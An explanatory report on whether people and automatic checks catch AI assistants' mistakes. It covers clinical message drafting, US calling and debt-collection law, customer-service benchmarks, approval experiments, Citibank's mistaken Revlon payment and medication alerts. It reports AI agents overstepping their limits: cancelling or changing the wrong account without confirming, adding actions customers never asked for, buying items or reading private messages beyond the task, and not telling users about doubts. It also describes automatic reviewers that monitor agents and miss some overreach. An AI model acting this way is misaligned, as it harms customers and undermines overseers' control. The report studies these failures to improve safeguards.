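In practice, clinicians ignore most AI drafts, which should keep some errors from reaching patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies. Clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts in one live trial and an average of 20% in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a ten-month study of more than 55,000 messages, in which clinicians used about one draft in five and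 response times improved by 7%. None of these figures measures how many errors reached patients.

In a 2026 field study at Columbia University's medical centre, replies went out 29.5% faster when clinicians used an AI drafting tool, but overall response times rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced it, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*. Clinicians have to read and correct a draft even if they then discard it. They may also have used drafts mainly for easy questions, which they would have answered quickly anyway. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, notes that the study was retrospective, so it cannot easily separate these explanations. Its reported results cover response times and after-hours work, but not the error rate of the messages sent.

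Newer models still write differently from doctors. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth study, compares six models' drafts with clinicians' replies. It draws on 146,000 conversations with 10,105 patients, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The models, which included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to name a cause and suggest a treatment where a clinician would first have asked when the pain started. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) reports that they did better on scheduling and prescription refills. A difference from one clinician's reply is not necessarily an error, since the oncologists in the Boston simulation barely agreed with each other, but a missing question about symptoms could easily matter.

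Better drafts may need less editing, but that does not make them safe to send unread. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, October 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages without knowing the source of each reply. Drafts from the record-system company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 for the hospital's system built on GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for its system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected the hospital's drafts to need less editing. The study did not measure actual editing time or patient outcomes, and it did not establish that the drafts were clinically safe.

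Clinics can reduce the time physicians spend editing AI-drafted messages without asking a model for medical judgement. Poursoltan and colleagues, whose research Xi (2026) summarises in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, found that clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most in total. A template that reads the date from the booking system could prevent many of those scheduling edits. For a message about symptoms, the clinician could record how urgent it is before the draft appears, so that she forms her own view first.

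### Rules for calls, collectors and brokers

American law holds companies responsible for the messages they send, and several of the rules apply no matter how the company produced the text or voice. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A company therefore generally needs a person's consent before an assistant calls their mobile phone with such a voice. For marketing calls, the FCC's rules require written consent.

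The person called can claim $500 per illegal call, and up to $1,500 if the company broke the law knowingly. If an assistant called 10,000 people from the wrong list, the company could owe $5 million to $15 million. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act, so a court could disagree with the FCC that the Act covers AI voices. That seems unlikely, since the statute itself uses the word "artificial". The restriction covers calls a company makes, so it does not stop a bank from using an AI voice to answer customers' calls.

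Regulation F, in effect since November 2021, limits when and how often debt collectors may contact debtors. It presumes that a collector breaks the law if it calls more than seven times in seven days about one debt, or calls again within seven days of speaking to the debtor about it. Calls, texts and emails are generally prohibited before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. in the debtor's time zone. The cap on calls does not count texts, but excessive texting can still be harassment. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew several advisory opinions on debt collection but left the regulation in place.

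A collector must also generally keep a debt secret from the debtor's family, friends and employer. Regulation F describes a form of voicemail that collectors can safely leave. It gives a company name that does not reveal the nature of the business, a person to contact and a telephone number, and asks for a call back. An assistant that added "about your overdue hospital bill" would lose that protection, and the debtor's daughter might hear the message. This is a good reason to have the assistant play a fixed recording instead of composing its own message. Most of these rules apply to outside collectors and not to a shop that collects its own debts, but the shop's customers have the same interest in privacy.

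FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, generally requires a qualified supervisor to approve a written communication before a brokerage firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages to 25 or fewer count as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve in advance. If an assistant sends the same fund recommendation to 20 clients on Monday and ten more on Thursday, the software would have to count recipients across conversations to detect that the message now needs approval. FINRA reminded firms in 2024 that its rules apply to AI-generated communications.

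### Health privacy and California's AI notice

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets a clinic contact a patient about her treatment, including with appointment reminders, without getting her written permission each time. The clinic must take reasonable care over what others might see or hear, and must accommodate a reasonable request to use a different address or number. Most marketing that uses her health information needs her written authorisation. If the clinic discloses her records to the wrong person, it cannot undo the disclosure, and it generally has to notify her within 60 days of discovering the breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised.

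California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. In a chat, the notice must stay on screen throughout. Messages about scheduling and billing are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

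The exemption gives clinics a reason to have somebody read each message, but it applies even if the review is careless. If the 2025 experiment had involved real patients in California, a physician who read the draft about the sick child and missed the ketoacidosis could have sent the parents dangerous advice without any notice that a model wrote it.

TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* describes interviews with 40 patients. Nearly all insisted that a clinician review AI drafts, and most also wanted to know when AI had written one. The researchers recommend a form of approval gate, software that prevents clinicians from sending drafts they have not reviewed. Disclosing AI's involvement may do little to reduce patients' goodwill. Hu and colleagues describe a survey of 1,455 people whose satisfaction fell only slightly when they learned that AI was involved.

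### A reminder, a fraud warning and a live chat

Suppose a clinic texts a patient, "Your appointment at the HIV clinic is on Tuesday at 10:15," and her flatmate sees it on her locked phone. Staff approval would not prevent this, because an employee cannot know who is looking at the phone. Leaving out the clinic's name protects the patient, but she may go to the wrong building if she has appointments in two. By default, the reminder should give only the date and time and ask her to log in for the place. She can choose fuller reminders in advance. The clinic should also check that the sender's name and telephone number do not identify the clinic.

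A fraud warning has to go out at once, because waiting for an employee to approve it gives the thief more time. The assistant can send a fixed message that names the payment and asks the customer to call the number on her card. The message should contain no link, because thieves send fake warnings with links. If someone recently changed the customer's phone number, the message should also go to the old number. In the United States, the FCC exempts fraud alerts from its consent requirement if, among other conditions, they are free to the customer, contain no marketing and number no more than three in three days for each incident.

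The need for speed does not justify letting a bank's assistant warn every customer at once without approval. An employee should first approve the wording and the list of recipients, and the bank should have someone available to do this at night. If the assistant wrongly told 300,000 people that thieves had their card details, and a tenth of them called for six minutes each, the bank would face 3,000 hours of calls. Customers whose money was actually being stolen would have to wait in the same queue.

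Requiring an employee to approve every live-chat reply keeps customers waiting and takes staff time. If a shop's assistant writes 12,000 replies a day and an employee needs 20 seconds to approve each, the shop needs about 67 hours of staff time a day. The assistant should therefore answer ordinary questions without approval. When an employee has to decide, the assistant should tell the customer how long the decision will probably take.

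If a patient types that she has chest pain, the clinic's software should immediately alert a nurse and show the patient a fixed message, written by clinicians, that tells her to call an ambulance. It should not wait for an employee or for a carefully worded draft. Some of these warnings will be false alarms, such as when the patient has indigestion. Clinicians can reduce false alarms by revising the list of symptoms that trigger the message, but the assistant should not be able to suppress it during a chat.

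## Whether assistants ask first and whether reviewers catch errors

Many AI assistants have a written instruction to ask before they act, but no software that blocks the action until a person approves it. The assistant may act without asking or ask about the wrong record, and the person who answers may approve a mistake. Most tests of these failures use invented customers, so they are better evidence of how mistakes happen than of how often they happen at real banks and shops.

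### Service tests that require a yes

The best-known tests of customer-service assistants are the τ-bench family, from the software company Sierra. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes. The assistant gets a written policy and tools that can read and change a database. In *τ-bench* (2024), the airline policy requires the assistant to list the details of any booking change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces the retail policy, which has the same rule for cancelling, modifying, returning or exchanging an order. *τ²-Bench* (2025) keeps the rule for airlines.

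An assistant passes mainly by leaving the database in the right state, so it can pass even if it cancels the right order without asking. The scores are therefore evidence of how often assistants get the job wrong, but poor evidence of how often they ask first. *Bank-World* (2026), a newer test of banking work, also counts cases in which the total balance is right but the assistant broke an approval requirement or paid someone not entitled to the money.

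Retail scores have risen well above the 51% that GPT-4.1 averaged in Oh and colleagues' tests. The highest score on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* is 91.9%, for Claude Opus 4.6, though the site has verified none of its listed results. On the airline tasks, Shopot's *τ²-Bench Airline* lists Claude Fable 5 first, with 79.9%. An assistant can fail a task without making a harmful write, for example by wrongly refusing a return. Still, failure rates of about 8% and 20% are far above the one in 640 at which confirming account closures stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example.

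Banking tasks are harder because the assistant first has to find the bank's rules. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes τ-Banking, in which the rules are spread over 698 documents and an average task takes 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The two policies interact, so an assistant that handles the requests in the wrong order leaves an incorrect record. The best model passed 25.5% of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%.

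Average scores hide how consistent an assistant is. τ-Banking therefore also reports pass^k, which *Learning on the Job* (2026) defines as the share of tasks that an assistant solves in all k independent attempts. If it has probability p_i of solving task i, the expected value is

pass^k = average of p_i^k over all tasks

GPT-5.5 solved 20.6% of the tasks four times in a row. If it had the same 37.4% chance on every task, it would have done so on only 0.374⁴, or about 2%, of them, so it must be dependable on some tasks and nearly always wrong on others. A bank could therefore test each type of request many times and let the assistant act only on the types it consistently gets right.

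Sierra also found that many models carry out the right action and then add something the customer never asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute after ordering a replacement card. If the customer had to confirm each write, they could stop the dispute. The assistant's confidence would not help identify the unwanted action, because the assistant presumably rates it as useful.

Simulated customers may be easier or harder to serve than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines this by replacing simulated customers with people on 165 retail and airline tasks, keeping the assistant and scoring the same.

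### Acting on the only record in view

An assistant can follow an instruction exactly and still change the wrong person's account. Suppose a user asks it to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the search displays one reservation but reports two matches. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* that the assistant may cancel only if it confirms that only one reservation matches, asks the user, or tells the user about the doubt while the cancellation can still be undone.

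The study tested 36 language models on 16 such requests, changing only what the search returned. When there was a single matching record, the models acted in 80% of runs. When the search displayed one record but gave a count of two, they still acted in 54% of runs, and 23 of the 36 models acted more often than not. When it displayed both records, the rate fell to 20%. Most of the models could report the count correctly when asked about it separately, so they acted without using information they had.

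The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did much better. When the search's match count included a second record, they always opened it and then never acted. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

No improvement in the model can fix that last case. Let q₁ be the probability that an assistant acts before asking anything when one record matches, and q₂ the probability when two match. Zhao and colleagues prove that

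|q₁ − q₂| ≤ d

where d measures how different the tools' results look in the two situations, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If the search hides the second record completely, d is 0 and the assistant must act equally often in both situations. An instruction to be careful can make it ask more often, but it will then ask just as often when there is nothing to ask about. In the experiment, one such instruction cut acting from 54% to 9% when the search counted a second record, but most models also became much less willing to act when only one existed.

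More encouragingly, a user's false statement made models less likely to act. When a user asked to delete a folder whose record counted one item inside, 27 models acted in 67% of runs. When the user added "It is empty", they acted in only 28%. Most of the models seem to have treated the statement as something to check. A customer who explains why she thinks an action is safe may therefore get more protection than one who gives only the instruction.

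Zhao and colleagues then added a second customer, with the same name and postcode, to 87 of τ-bench's retail tasks. The original search tool returns only the first match. When that match was the added customer, 13 models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about one in five. These errors occurred even though the retail policy already required an explicit yes before each change.

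The researchers compared four search tools, using a simulated shopper who knew her street address. The results are averages over both orders of the two customers.

| What the search returns | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
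| Nothing until the shopper's street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When only one customer had that name, the models completed 66.0% of the tasks, so the street check did not reduce task completion. When the street was partly hidden, the assistant named the other customer's street in nearly two-thirds of eligible conversations while asking the shopper which address was hers, although the results in the table look almost as good. Anyone who knows the shopper's address can pass the street check, so it is not equivalent to a login.

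Asking helped only when the answer could distinguish between the two accounts. For example, "Is this your account, Yara?" does not help if both customers are called Yara. The two newest models made 14 changes after raising a doubt about the account. Ten of these followed an answer that could not settle the doubt, and none followed an answer that did.

These collisions are artificial. If one customer in 1,000 shares a name and postcode with another, the search puts the wrong one first half the time, and the assistant changes the wrong account in a quarter of those cases, then it makes one wrong change in 8,000 conversations. In a sample of 418 search tools, Zhao and colleagues found that about two in five of the general-purpose tools that limit their results don't indicate when there are more. But nearly all of those tools return at least ten records, so two matching customers would both appear.

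### Checking again before a write

An assistant that checks its own work before each write may need to interrupt people less. In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) tested this on τ²-bench in July. The model first labels each conversation simple or complex, using a short prompt. A request such as "exchange it if you have the size, otherwise refund me" counts as complex. Once a conversation is labeled complex, the software pauses each time the model proposes a write and has the same model check whether the call names the right record and whether it would block something the customer wants later. The model can then go ahead, correct the call, ask the customer or stop.

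Each of the 114 retail tasks was run four times and counted as passed if at least three runs succeeded. On the 61 tasks that involved conflicting demands, the extra check raised the number passed in all three combinations of models, from 37 to 45, from 48 to 53 and from 41 to 45. On the full set, two combinations improved, but the assistant built on GPT-5.5 fell from 96 tasks passed to 89.

Subtracting one set from the other shows that the loss occurred on the 53 routine tasks, where the GPT-5.5 assistant went from 48 passes to 36. Chen and colleagues report that in their retail results the software sent only conflicted tasks for extra checking. If that was also true of this assistant, the check cannot have caused the 12 losses. Chance alone may then change the scores by more than the gains of four to eight. The method looks promising for complicated requests, but the study is weak evidence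 of how much it helps.

The ten tasks in which the customer changed her mind when asked to confirm were among the hardest. Without the extra check, the main combination of models passed only four of them. A shopper who reads "return both lamps to your Visa card?" may realise she wants to keep one lamp, or prefers a gift card. The assistant then has to discard the action it prepared, build a new one and get her to confirm that too. Some assistants asked again after the customer had already said yes, so Chen and colleagues added a separate rule to push them to act.

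### OpenAI's confirmation rules

Developers also train some models to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes Operator, a 2025 assistant that used websites through a mouse and keyboard and was supposed to ask before steps such as completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI wanted a later version to ask before finalising anything that "affect[s] the state of the world", refuse high-risk tasks such as banking transactions, and require the user to watch while it worked on certain sites, including email.

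OpenAI's 2026 system card for its GPT-5.6 models, a published account of their tests and risks, has a section on confirmations during computer use. According to Tabbit's summary of the card, the largest model, Sol, scored 0.99 on high-risk communications, 0.98 on financial transactions and 0.93 on general confirmations. If each score is the share of required confirmations that Sol asked for, it would fail to ask before one in 50 financial transactions that need confirmation.

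The same summary reports that Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. A model can do this and still score well on the confirmation test, because the test covers only actions that OpenAI has already identified as needing confirmation and would not count other harmful actions.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears to be much better in this respect. Tenten, a website for developers, reports that the rate of unintended behaviour in OpenAI's internal test of computer use was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. OpenAI released the two models within a few months of each other, so an institution that measured its assistant's error rate in spring may be relying on a figure that is wrong by a factor of nine.

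### People who approve what they did not ask for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages.

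Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. Those in the last group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
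|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who approved each action blocked the most overreach but still let through about 40% of it. After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between the rules and the model's review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

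The rules did little to stop overreach because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 245 overreach actions the group faced, 148 went ahead, 133 because a participant approved them and 15 under an "allow" rule. No task required reading private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked that overreach without blocking any task, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

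The experiment does not establish why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules had already removed the dangerous requests. Each person in the rules group also saw only the actions that their own rules sent back, so their questions differed from the other groups'. Yan first assigned people at random, then added participants only to the rules group. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

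Overreach is not always harmful. In the group that approved each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding this action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and 12 let it read their recent bank transactions.

These rates are well below the 96% of errors that human approval is assumed to remove in CASEL's simulation and the 80% assumed in the earlier account-closure example. If an employee catches only 60% of wrong closures, review saves an average of $6 per closure instead of $8, which is still more than the $2.50 it costs. Even a poor reviewer can therefore be worth paying when mistakes are expensive. But a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong transfers still lets 40% through, so a bank should not rely on that review alone.

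Nobody in Yan's experiment could lose money, so people may take more care with their own accounts. Employees may take less care, because they review hundreds of requests about strangers. Trained reviewers do not always do better. The physicians who checked AI-drafted replies to patients missed at least 54 of 80 chances to catch an error.

### Three approvals for one wrong payment

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent them nearly $900 million of its own money instead. In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers, a 2021 decision by the federal district court in Manhattan, describes how this happened. The mistake involved no AI, but Citibank had the kind of human review that many people propose for AI assistants.

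The bank's loan software made it difficult to pay the interest alone. Staff therefore entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and directed the principal to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank. They needed to enter that account's number in three fields, "front", "fund" and "principal", but filled in only "principal".

Citibank required three people to handle such a payment. A contractor in India entered it, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in the United States approved it. All three believed that filling in "principal" was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but did not give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave, so the warning looked normal.

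Staff found the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and the district court ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022, two years after the payment.

Three reviewers are much less useful if they share a mistaken belief. If each independently catches 80% of errors, the chance that all three miss an error is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if in 10% of cases all three misunderstand the software in the same way and so miss the error, that chance rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or nearly 11%. A fourth reviewer with the same training would hardly reduce it.

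A simple automatic check comparing the payment with the interest due would have been better, because it would have held a payment more than 100 times the amount due. The manager would also have had a good chance of noticing the error if the screen had read "$894 million will leave the bank; interest due today is $7.8 million." The screen did not show what the software was about to do, so he relied on his mistaken belief about it when he approved the payment.

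### Medication alerts

For decades, hospitals have used software that interrupts people to prevent mistakes. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another, the record system shows a warning that the doctor can usually override. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

Prescribers are often right to override an alert. In a 2014 study, Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts in American outpatient clinics. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. At those rates, roughly a quarter of all alerts led to a bad override, and slightly more than a quarter interrupted the prescriber for no benefit. The useless interruptions may also contribute to the bad overrides through alert fatigue, because a doctor who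 has just dismissed ten pointless warnings has less reason to read the next one.

Making a warning impossible to ignore can cause other harm. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia. For one group, software almost completely blocked the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely when a patient takes both. The other group followed the hospitals' usual practice.

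Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the blocks, compared with 13.5% of similar cases in the other group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. These delays show that an approval gate in a hospital needs a quick way past it for patients who are exceptions, though four delays among a few hundred orders do not show that the block did more harm than good overall.

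### Approval rates and the cost of review

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that people who use Claude Code, its programming assistant, approve 93% of its requests for permission. Its study of agent autonomy also found that new users let the assistant run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while long-standing users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, which suggests that some had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That approach would work less well at a bank, because a bank can't easily recall a wire transfer.

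A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless. If 2% of an assistant's requests are wrong, an attentive reviewer who catches 80% of these and never refuses a good one will approve 98.4% of all requests, while a reviewer who clicks "yes" without reading will approve 100%. A manager who looks only at the approval rate could easily mistake one reviewer for the other. The approval logs that Hsu and colleagues would examine are therefore only grounds for suspecting carelessness, unless somebody also knows which requests were wrong.

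Human review of an assistant can cost more than running its language model. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of a banking customer-service agent's variable running costs, while the language model's processing made up 20% to 25%. Halving the oversight would therefore save more than eliminating the model's processing costs. Pan does not explain what McKinsey counted as oversight, and his company sells software to banks that build such agents, so the figure is best treated as a rough guide. It also leaves out what the bank would lose, without review, through errors that reviewers now catch.

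### Automatic limits in place of a reviewer

Pan argues that a human checkpoint should exist only where it changes the outcome. A stronger version is that automatic limits can be safer than an inattentive reviewer, because they apply the same rule to every request, however many there are, and engineers can test them before they are needed.

Several of the results above favor fixed checks over relying on people's answers or approval. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a fixed check of the shopper's street prevented every wrong-account change when she knew her street, while asking her questions often failed. At Citibank, comparing two numbers would have caught the error that three people missed. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the software had refused everything the model flagged, it would have blocked all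 the overreach.

It would also have blocked three of the 11 actions that the user's tasks required. That might be acceptable for an assistant that deletes files, but not for one that books a taxi to the airport. The model also made each decision only once, on seven cases written by the researcher, so its perfect record may not hold up in further tests. When Yan tested a model that sorts tools into categories so that a "never" rule can apply to them, it missed 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped. Anthropic reported that its automatic reviewer for Claude Code wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the assistant had gone too far.

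OpenAI's results suggest that automatic review helps most when the assistant is unreliable. According to Tenten, a feature called Auto-Review cut unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. The errors a better model still makes are probably harder for another model to detect.

Hsu and colleagues allow an agent to act without approval at T4, the highest of their five levels of autonomy. Their example is software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds. Other software must block any action outside the agent's limits, so a written policy limiting the agent to £100 would not be enough. If the agent cannot continue, it must fall back to a safe state that the bank has defined and tested, and somebody is told afterwards.

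The argument for automatic limits is convincing for errors that a rule can describe, such as too large an amount, a recipient not on the list or a street that does not match. It is much weaker for errors about what the customer meant, such as a £60 payment to the wrong J. Smith, which only the customer can spot, and it does not settle who should decide.

An institution can therefore use the limits to ask people fewer questions and save their attention for the ones only they can answer. Removing the reviewer before measuring what both the limits and the reviewer catch would be unwise. If the limits stop 95% of harmful errors in testing and the reviewer catches 60% of the rest, only 2% get through. If the reviewer catches almost none of the rest, the bank is paying for a review that adds delay and prevents few errors.

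### Making confirmation catch more errors

Asking fewer questions is the most obvious remedy for inattentive approval, and studies of hospital alerts provide some evidence for it. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared a hospital that graded its drug-interaction alerts by severity with one that displayed them all the same way. Clinicians accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. Neither study was randomised, so the hospitals and visits may have differed in other ways.

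In Yan's experiment, by contrast, both groups with fewer questions blocked less overreach than the group that answered all 18. A session of about two minutes may be too short for people to get tired. Asking fewer questions helps only if the questions removed are about harmless requests. A bank that saves time by no longer asking about half of its new payees also reduces protection.

Describing the consequences clearly should help, because reviewers can't catch an error that the screen doesn't show. Citibank's warning best illustrates this. But every participant in Yan's experiment saw a plain description of the action, including the amount or the recipient, and many still approved actions they had not asked for. For the most serious actions, an organization could require the reviewer to enter a fact instead of clicking a button. An employee who must type the amount due from the invoice before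 releasing a payment would notice if the screen showed a hundred times as much. This takes longer, so a bank could not use it for every refund.

Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. The software occasionally shows a reviewer a request known to be wrong, such as a refund on an order that never existed, and records whether she refuses it. The software must discard the request even if she approves it. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags.

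The planted errors may also make reviewers more attentive by making errors less rare. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in pictures of cluttered bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Errors are about as rare for someone reviewing an assistant that is right 99% of the time. A bank could plant enough errors to keep reviewers attentive, but each one takes time from real requests, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors if they all look alike.

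A test with only a few planted errors gives a poor estimate of how many errors a reviewer misses. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors, since someone with that miss rate has a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. If she catches 100 in a row, that upper limit falls to about 3%. A manager should use the results to improve the screen and the workload before blaming the reviewer. If 30 employees all miss the same planted error, the problem is probably the screen.

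Caps limit the damage when everyone misses a mistake. They work best when the limit depends on the transaction. A fixed cap of $10 million would have stopped Citibank's payment, but it would also have stopped many correct ones, and staff might have learned to approve held payments without checking them. A rule that holds any interest payment above twice the amount due would have interrupted staff far less often.

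A delay gives people time to cancel. Yan suggested a short countdown before reversible actions so that the user can stop the assistant, but did not test it. Citibank's staff noticed their mistake within a day, so an overnight hold would probably have spared the bank two years in court. It would also have made the interest payment late. A delay is therefore easier to use for a transfer between savings accounts than for a payment due today.

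The notice that starts the delay should come from ordinary software rather than the assistant. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 models an action they could undo. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. A customer can't cancel an action she hasn't been told about. Her silence also doesn't count as approval, so a delay suits actions the assistant may take on its own but can't replace confirmation for the others.

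Audits show what the reviewers and the limits missed. An employee takes a random sample of completed actions and compares each with the original request, the record and the policy. If 300 sampled refunds contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The audit should rely on this kind of evidence rather than on people's opinions of how well the system protects them. Yan's participants reported feeling equally in control whichever method they used, although one method let through far more than the others.

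An audit can justify changing the rules, though it cannot recover money that has already gone. Suppose a shop's reviewers approve 5,000 small refunds in a month and change none of them. If an audit finds almost no errors, the shop can stop requiring approval for refunds of that size. If it finds 100 errors, the reviewers approved all of them without objecting.
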